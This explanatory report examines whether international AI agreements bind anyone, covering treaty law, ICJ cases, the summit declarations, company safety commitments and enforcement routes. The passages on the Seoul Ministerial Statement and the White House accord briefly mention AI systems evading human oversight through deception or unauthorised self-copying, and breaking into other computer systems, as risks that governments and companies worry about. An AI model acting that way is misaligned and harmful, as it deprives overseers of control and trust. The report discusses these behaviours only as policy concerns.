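# Enforcing international AI agreements through domestic law: summit declarations and binding conventions

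## When is an international agreement on AI legally binding?

Governments have made two kinds of agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), non-binding declarations and binding treaties. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, which expresses shared concern about the risks of advanced AI but imposes no legal duties. Ten months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention). The treaty is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force.

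Most international texts on AI, like the Bletchley Declaration, are what lawyers call non-binding instruments, or soft law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 documents from bodies such as the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It describes the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, as political commitments without legal force. Although 193 countries joined the UNESCO recommendation, their support does not make it a treaty.

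### What makes a text a treaty

The basic rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs treaties between states. It has been in force since 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States never ratified it, but international courts apply most of its rules even to states that are not parties, as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states.

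Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whether it consists of one document or several, and "whatever its particular designation". Governments can therefore call a treaty a convention, a pact, a protocol or an exchange of letters without changing its legal force. The definition covers only states, but the European Union, which treaty law treats as an international organisation, has also signed the AI Convention. This makes little difference here because, under Article 3, the Vienna rules still apply among the states in a treaty that also includes organisations, and a companion convention of 1986 has nearly identical rules for organisations.

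The hard part of the definition is the phrase "governed by international law". Two governments can write down detailed promises, sign them at a ceremony and still intend them only as political commitments. A reader can't tell from the definition alone whether the governments meant to be legally bound, and most of the litigation has been about that question.

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges each party to perform it in good faith (*pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform. If a state ratifies the AI Convention and its parliament then votes down the legislation needed to carry it out, the state is in breach of its obligations to the other parties and cannot use the vote as a defence. Article 46 makes one narrow exception, for a state whose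 consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties.

Article 27 governs only what a state can say to other states. It does not require that state's judges to disapply a statute that conflicts with the treaty, and the national constitution determines whether they may do so.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state usually becomes bound by a multilateral treaty in stages. Negotiators settle the text, and the organisation that hosts them opens it for signature. A state that signs endorses the text and signals that it means to consider joining. Signature alone can bind a state if the text says so or the negotiators agree that it will, but treaties that call for changes in domestic law normally require ratification as well.

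Under the Vienna Convention, ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The parliamentary vote called "ratification" in everyday speech is a domestic step that many constitutions require first. The state ratifies when its government then delivers a formal instrument to the treaty's depositary, which for the AI Convention is the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. If parliament votes in favor but the government does not deliver the instrument, the state remains outside the treaty. "Acceptance" and "approval" are other names for the same act, and "accession" is the usual route for a state that did not sign.

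A treaty does not bind a state that has ratified it until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's own text sets the conditions for this, usually a minimum number of ratifications. If the text is silent, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every state that took part in the negotiations to consent to be bound. The Council of Europe's AI Convention sets a minimum number of ratifications and is not yet in force.

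Until it ratifies, a signatory has one duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has ratified owes the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed the AI Convention, but signature alone does not oblige them to pass a law, set up an oversight body or offer anyone a remedy. It forbids only conduct that would make later performance pointless. Lawyers disagree about how much conduct that covers for a human rights treaty, where there is no tariff to raise or weapon to move before the treaty takes effect. A signatory can also end the duty by making clear that it will not join. The United States did this in May 2002 with a letter to the UN Secretary-General about the statute of the International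 Criminal Court, which it had signed about sixteen months earlier.

### How tribunals decide whether a text binds

The leading case arose from a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean continental shelf, the seabed off their coasts. On 31 May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué, which nobody had signed or initialled. It recorded their decision that the two countries should settle their problems by negotiation, and the shelf question before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In August 1976 Greece brought the case alone and cited the communiqué as proof that Turkey had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Greece relied on the French text, in which the prime ministers had "decided" that the problems "must" be solved. Turkey replied that the communiqué was not an agreement, and that if it were, Turkey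 would have had to ratify it.

In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf*, the International Court of Justice (1978) said it knew of no rule that would stop a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement to take a dispute to court. Whether the communiqué was binding depended on the nature of the transaction rather than the document's form, and the court judged that nature above all from the text's "actual terms" and "the particular circumstances in which it was drawn up".

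The judges noted that the communiqué's terms also brought forward a meeting of experts on the continental shelf, which was hard to reconcile with an immediate and unqualified commitment to litigate. The circumstances were stronger evidence against Greece. In February 1975 Turkey had welcomed the idea of a joint submission to the Court, after talks to settle its terms, and nothing suggested that it had changed its position by May. Greece continued to describe a special agreement as "necessary" after the Brussels meeting. The Court also found no occasion before the lawsuit on which Greece had cited the communiqué as a ground for suing alone. The Court held by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction.

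The ruling is often read too broadly. The judges held that the prime ministers had not consented to a unilateral lawsuit, and expressly declined to say whether the communiqué had other legal effects. The ruling therefore offers little support for the idea that communiqués never bind, but it does support reading them closely.

Sixteen years later the Court took the same approach and reached the opposite result. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about taking their territorial dispute to the Court. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) the Court held that the minutes were a treaty because they listed commitments that both sides had accepted. Mathias Forteau, a French jurist who reviewed this case law in a United Nations report of February 2025, points out that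 the Court saw no need to ask what the ministers might have intended. He takes this to exclude only intentions announced after the event. That seems the better reading, since a rule that ignored intention altogether would be hard to reconcile with the Court's later cases. On either reading, a minister who signs definite commitments cannot undo them by explaining afterwards that they were only notes.

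The parties' intention has since become the main test. When Bolivia argued in 2018 that Chile had bound itself to negotiate Bolivian access to the Pacific, the Court asked whether the terms, the subject matter and the conditions of the negotiations showed that the parties meant to be legally bound. Bolivia relied partly on a declaration that the two presidents had signed at Charaña in 1975. The Court said the declaration could have been a treaty if the parties had shown such an intention, but it found none. In Forteau's reading of the cases, the judges now treat wording and context as evidence of intention, with no presumption for or against a binding agreement.

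The South China Sea arbitration between the Philippines and China is the closest of these cases to AI diplomacy, because the tribunal had to decide whether a declaration among many states was legally binding. In 2002 China and the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopted a Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea. If it was a binding agreement to settle disputes by negotiation, it might have barred the Philippines from going to arbitration. Like a treaty, it had a preamble, was signed by foreign ministers and used the word "Parties" throughout. But the tribunal held in 2015 that it was a political document. It said that a binding agreement must show "a clear intention to establish rights and obligations", and that the states' later conduct may help to settle what they intended. Much of the declaration reaffirmed duties that the states already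 had, and they spent years afterwards negotiating a separate code of conduct. The tribunal also found that other joint statements by China and the Philippines were not binding, even though they used the word "agree", because the language around that word was political and aspirational.

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. The International Court of Justice found that the Maroua Declaration of 1975, between Cameroon and Nigeria, was a treaty because it fixed a boundary. It also found that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty. But in May 2025 it held that a document titled a convention, on which Gabon relied against Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with the force of law.

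The test is easy to apply to the two AI texts. The AI Convention has clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal, which would make no sense in a political statement, and the Bletchley Declaration has none of these. The test will be harder to apply to documents that fall between the two, such as a memorandum on testing AI models in which two governments mix general aims with dated, specific undertakings.

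### The International Law Commission's work in 2026

Non-binding agreements have become common enough that the International Law Commission is trying to clarify their legal status. The UN General Assembly established the Commission, a body of jurists, in 1947 to codify and develop international law. It took up the topic of "non-legally binding international agreements" in 2023, with Forteau as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. Progress has been slow. According to the Commission's 2025 report, a shortened session left no time to debate his second report in plenary, and a working group of all the members met once to discuss it instead.

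The debate took place in spring 2026. The Commission's drafting committee settled five draft conclusions in May, and the committee's chair, Fife, presented them on 5 June (Fife, 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*). *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) reports that the Commission then provisionally adopted all five. The conclusions are meant as clarification, and states have no duty to follow them.

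The central test is whether the participants shared an intention to be legally bound. Without that common intention, an agreement is not binding. Participants may state their intention expressly. If they have not, a reader has to establish it case by case from a set of indicators taken together. The Commission has not yet written the list of indicators, which Forteau is due to propose in 2027, so government lawyers still lack the part that would most help them with an ambiguous text.

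The members argued most about texts that say they are not legally binding. Forteau had proposed that an express statement, either way, should be "sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. The adopted version covers only statements that a text is not binding, and calls them "normally sufficient". Fife explains this caution with the example of a text that disclaims legal force in one clause and provides for the settlement of disputes in another. Some members wanted a disclaimer to create a presumption. Others feared that this would let governments write obligations throughout a text and cancel them with a standard disclaimer. The members also noted that the lack of a disclaimer does not make a text binding, which matters for the Bletchley Declaration because it has none.

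Under this definition, a non-binding agreement creates no rights or obligations "as such" and "under international law". It can still help a court interpret an existing treaty, and it may have binding effects in a participant's domestic law. Forteau notes that in several related cases, British courts reviewed government decisions based on memorandums that everyone accepted were not treaties. In one of these cases, in 2023, the Supreme Court held the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda unlawful.

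### Three questions about enforcement

A person harmed by an AI system will want to know whether a text is a treaty, and also whether the state owes other states a duty under it, whether someone can rely on its rules in that state's courts, and whether any authority, such as a regulator or a prosecutor, acts on them in practice.

Whether an agreement binds states, whether national courts apply it and whether it is enforced in practice are separate questions, and the answers can differ. International law determines the duties between states. Even when a duty is clear, a breach may lead only to a diplomatic protest, because an international court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, as Greece found. Each state's constitution determines what effect a treaty has in its courts. Some states treat a ratified treaty as part of domestic law at once, while others require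 the legislature to enact it first. Enforcement in practice depends on powers, budgets and political will.

| Text | Does the state owe the duty to other states? | Can a person rely on it in the state's courts? | Does an authority enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No | No | No |
| UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, in England | Yes | Not directly; Parliament has not enacted it | No national body can compel compliance with it as a treaty |
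| AI Convention once in force, in a Party whose courts apply treaties directly but whose regulators have no powers under it | Yes | Perhaps, if the provision is precise enough | No |
| Financial Action Task Force Recommendations, in the United Kingdom | No | Yes, through the national rules that carry them out | Yes |

The United Kingdom ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1991, so it has a legal obligation to the other parties to follow it. But English courts cannot apply a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in a 2021 case about limits on child benefits. A UN committee reviews the country's record and publishes recommendations it cannot enforce.

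The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its Recommendations are not a treaty, but governments have written them into their own law, and banks spend heavily to comply. In 2021 Britain's financial regulator prosecuted the bank NatWest under such regulations, and a London court fined it about £265 million.

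## What did the AI summits commit anyone to?

Governments have held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced at least one text for governments to endorse, and companies also made promises at Seoul and New Delhi.

| Text | Who endorsed it | United States | China | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
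| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | None |

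The word "shall", with which treaty drafters normally impose a duty, appears in none of them. The governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "resolve".

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government published the first text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, in 2023. Much of it describes the risks of frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. Governments "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Together they "resolve" to cooperate on safe AI, intensify that cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research, and continue a global dialogue. The declaration gives no government a task with a deadline. The governments look forward to meeting again in 2024, and they accept that national approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal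 frameworks". The document ends with a list of the countries "represented" at the summit, and New Zealand joined almost a year later.

The AI Seoul Summit produced three government texts in two days, and the Australian government reproduces them all in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, in which they "support" efforts to create AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In an annexed Statement of Intent, they "articulate our shared ambition" to link these institutes in an international network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are not listed in this one. China sent a delegation that joined the discussions on AI safety, according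 to a closing press release from the UK government (2024), but it endorsed none of the three texts.

The Ministerial Statement is the most specific document any of the summits produced. The ministers named the capabilities that worried them, such as helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight through deception or unauthorised self-copying. They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds beyond which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

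### Two sentences under the treaty test

A text binds states only if they shared an intention to be legally bound, which a court infers from the terms and the circumstances. The closest the Bletchley Declaration comes to a binding commitment is its sentence on frontier risks, in which governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" so as to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". "Resolve" is a firm verb, but the sentence doesn't specify how much cooperation is enough, and "as appropriate" leaves each government to judge whether to act at all. A court therefore could not tell from this sentence what counts as a breach.

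The Seoul sentence on thresholds is a harder case because it has a definite subject and a date. But ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" ahead of Paris. A government may change its plans. The ministers did not promise to produce proposals, and any they did produce would only have been for consideration. Whether the sentence committed them to anything would be a much closer question if it had said that each participant shall submit its thresholds to the next summit.

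The circumstances also suggest that the texts were not binding, and the clearest evidence comes from EU documents. In *End of written procedure* (2023), dated two days before the Bletchley summit, the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, recorded its approval of the summit text under the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments". *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) notes that, before the Seoul summit, the European Commission told the member states that all three texts "would take the form of non-binding instruments". These documents are strong evidence that the EU, at least, was not bound. They show only what one participant intended, and the others might in theory have meant something else, but it would be odd if the same sentences bound the remaining governments to one another.

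The Seoul ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". Those obligations are legally binding, but they come from the older treaties, and the ministers added nothing to them.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated the list,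 bringing the total to 20.

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. The text has three intended outcomes, as the entry in the policy database AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also notes. These are managing risk, being accountable for it, and being open about it. Eight numbered commitments fill them out:

1. Assess the risks of frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
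2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them.
3. Explain how the company will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot bring the risks back below the threshold.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
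6. Maintain internal governance, with clear roles and enough resources, to carry out the first five commitments.
7. Publish how the company is carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Share more detail with trusted bodies such as the home government.
8. Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

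The fourth commitment is the strongest, since a company that honoured it might have to abandon a product. In its press release, the UK government described it as a promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks the companies cannot sufficiently mitigate. That slightly overstates the commitment, because it depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself under the second commitment, though the text expects companies to take outside views into account. A company that sets a higher threshold promises less, and companies can revise their frameworks later.

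Legally, these are not agreements between states, and a company cannot become party to a treaty by signing something at a summit. Two governments arranged the announcement, but that does not change its legal status. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), which concerned an oil concession that Iran had granted to a British company in 1933. Britain had taken an earlier dispute with Iran over the company to the League of Nations, whose mediation led to the concession. Britain argued that the concession was therefore also a treaty between the two governments. The Court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, to which Britain was not a party.

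In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the governments "note" the companies' promises but do not adopt them as their own. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "notes" and "takes note of" are neutral terms that express neither approval nor disapproval. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that when Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

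### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit moved away from safety. Its statement, in the copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, jobs, and sustainability "for people and the planet". Its concrete products are a platform for public-interest AI projects and an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. On safety, the signatories "commend" the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but do not mention the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had planned to propose by then.

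China, India, Japan and all 27 member states of the EU signed the statement. The number of signatories later reached 64, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The British government also complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. The United States gave no immediate reason, though Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

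Signing would have created no legal duty, so the two governments that refused evidently thought that endorsing the words would harm them politically. Endorsement also did not commit a government to joining the statement's main project, the public interest platform. Italy voted for the EU to endorse the statement, but in a note attached to *End of written procedure* (2025) it reserved the right to decide later whether to join the platform, because too few details were available.

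The United States and Britain both signed again in New Delhi a year later. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, including China and Russia. Fortune (2026) counted 88 when the declaration appeared, so the list grew afterwards.

The declaration's wording helps explain its breadth. The participants "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of AI uses, a network of scientific institutions and several other initiatives, nearly all of them labelled "voluntary". That word appears ten times, and "safety" does not appear at all. In the section on risk, which is about "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, the participants recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". No clause disclaims legal force for the declaration as a whole, but verbs as weak as "take note" and "recognise" make such a clause almost unnecessary.

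Thirteen Indian and foreign developers separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), they promised to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Neither commitment would require a company to hold back a model.

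### The voluntary texts of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and the order telling federal agencies to use the term left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

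The companies committed to four layers of control. They will monitor what their frontier models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor will also assess it. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. These commitments are more specific about oversight than the Seoul commitments, which leave open whether any outsider takes part. However, the accounts of the accord include nothing like the Seoul promise to abandon a model that a company cannot make safe.

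Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

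The accord's deadlines came two months later, on 3 December, when the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). These deadlines make the accord easier to check than any of the summit declarations. But it is an arrangement between one government and six companies, so it gives the United States no obligations to another state.

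Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

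### What the summits produced

The summits left behind some working institutions. Britain launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, according to a written ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten governments and the EU met ten AI companies at a separate Bletchley session to discuss working together on tests. Six months later, the same ten governments and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and agreed to form the network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

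The Bletchley summit also started the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The ministers at Seoul had resolved to support further reports of this kind, and that promise is among the easiest in the summit texts to match to a result.

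It is less clear how much credit the declarations deserve. The Bletchley text does not mention a safety institute. Britain had announced its institute a week before the summit, paid for it from its own budget, and could have done both without any declaration. The summits themselves probably had more effect than the texts, because a host wants something to announce and other governments don't want to arrive with nothing. The network is stronger evidence that the texts mattered, since leaders wrote down the ambition in May and officials met in November.

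### Why governments chose a non-binding form

Governments can approve a political declaration quickly because no parliament has to vote. The EU's member states took three days to approve the Bletchley text. For Paris, the Council sent out *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 5 February 2025, asked for answers by noon the next day, and had them all by that evening. A treaty that needs ratification could not have kept pace with summits held six to twelve months apart.

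The non-binding form also made it easier for the two leading AI powers to take part. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, whereas the executive can endorse a declaration alone. China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting binding limits on frontier AI from the other as quickly. But the non-binding form was not always enough to bring them together. China did not endorse the Seoul texts, the United States did not endorse the Paris one, and neither signed the Paris Call.

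Declarations are also easy to revise, which matters because AI changes between meetings. The Seoul ministers could write about deception and self-copying by AI systems six months after a declaration that referred only to "unintended issues of control", without following an amendment procedure. But governments can remove language just as easily. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the New Delhi summit, governments had dropped the word "safety" from the declaration without having to withdraw from any agreement.

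## What happens when a summit promise is not kept?

A government or company that breaks a summit promise may face criticism, but no court or regulator can penalise it for the breach itself. Researchers, journalists and campaigners do most of the checking, relying largely on what the companies publish. A regulator can act only if the conduct also breaks a law, such as a ban on deceptive business practices or one of the newer statutes on AI developers.

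### Who published a safety framework?

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Nine months later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. A month after that, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which is consistent with that figure. So at most 12 companies met the deadline, unless one published a framework and then withdrew it.

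Some of the other companies have still not fully kept the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has no published framework. Its reviewers also urge Mistral AI to publish a full one. The promise required little new from the leading companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind had released its own a few days before the Seoul summit.

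Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, also scored the content of the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%.

These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul text, which is much less demanding than nuclear regulation. The study also covers only written policies, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. But the second Seoul commitment is about setting risk thresholds, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Many wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company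 has kept its promise.

### Scores for the White House commitments and the AI Safety Index

Researchers have checked an earlier set of promises more directly. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and watermarking. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

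The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, as the same section reports.)

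A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures private. High scores can also be misleading. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received credit automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%.

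It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise even without the commitments.

The AI Safety Index is broader and more subjective. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores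 as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The experts graded general safety practice, and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so an F does not show that a company broke a promise.

The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had made a similar promise in Seoul. But a company that can revise its own thresholds can weaken that promise in stages without clearly breaking it.

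### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety testing. It said the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to the missing report in a Fortune article, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, a summary of how a model was built and tested. A longer report followed in late June.

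On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their open letter and now lists 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The letter relies mainly on the eighth commitment, under which companies explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks. The model card had no substantive detail about outside testing, and Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute was involved. The signatories also rejected the argument that an "experimental" label excused the delay, because anyone on the internet could use the model.

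Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said that the UK institute and other outside testers check the company's models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

The Seoul text does not require a separate report for each model, set a date for one, or define deployment, so Google could argue that a report in June was soon enough. The parliamentarians had the better case on outside testing, because Google confirmed the institute's role only after months of questions. But nobody had the authority to decide which reading was right. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to treat any public release as deployment, set a timetable for its reports, and name its outside testers, and Google was free to refuse all three requests.

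The definition of a frontier model is similarly open to dispute. Nolan notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks.

### Why nobody can sue on the summit texts

A government cannot sue another over the declarations, because they create no obligation between states. It also cannot take Google or OpenAI to the International Court of Justice over the companies' commitments, because only states can be parties to cases there.

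A company has no contract claim against a rival that breaks a summit promise, because the signatories made parallel promises to the public and did not contract with each other. A company that spends heavily on safety testing therefore cannot recover its costs from one that does not.

Members of the public would also have difficulty enforcing the Seoul commitments in court. English and American courts enforce a promise mainly when it is part of a contract, which normally requires each side to give something in return, and the public gave the companies nothing. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but a claimant would have to show that she relied on a general statement made at a summit and what she lost by doing so.

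A British claimant might ask a court to enforce the government's summit promise. English courts can hold a public body to a promise that is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". But the governments at Bletchley resolved only to act "as appropriate", and that qualification would probably defeat the claim.

### Can a broken promise count as deception?

Consumer law offers an indirect route to enforcing a summit promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company had no legal duty to make the statement. The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency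 accused it of violating an earlier order on its privacy promises.

A safety commitment is harder to use in a deception case than a privacy policy. A company that promises to publish a framework and then fails to do so has not necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have meant to publish when it made the promise. If it says it already tests every model before release, that is a claim about present fact, and investigators can check it against the company's records. Many of the Seoul commitments are promises about future conduct, but companies repeat them in the present tense when they describe their products or answer critics.

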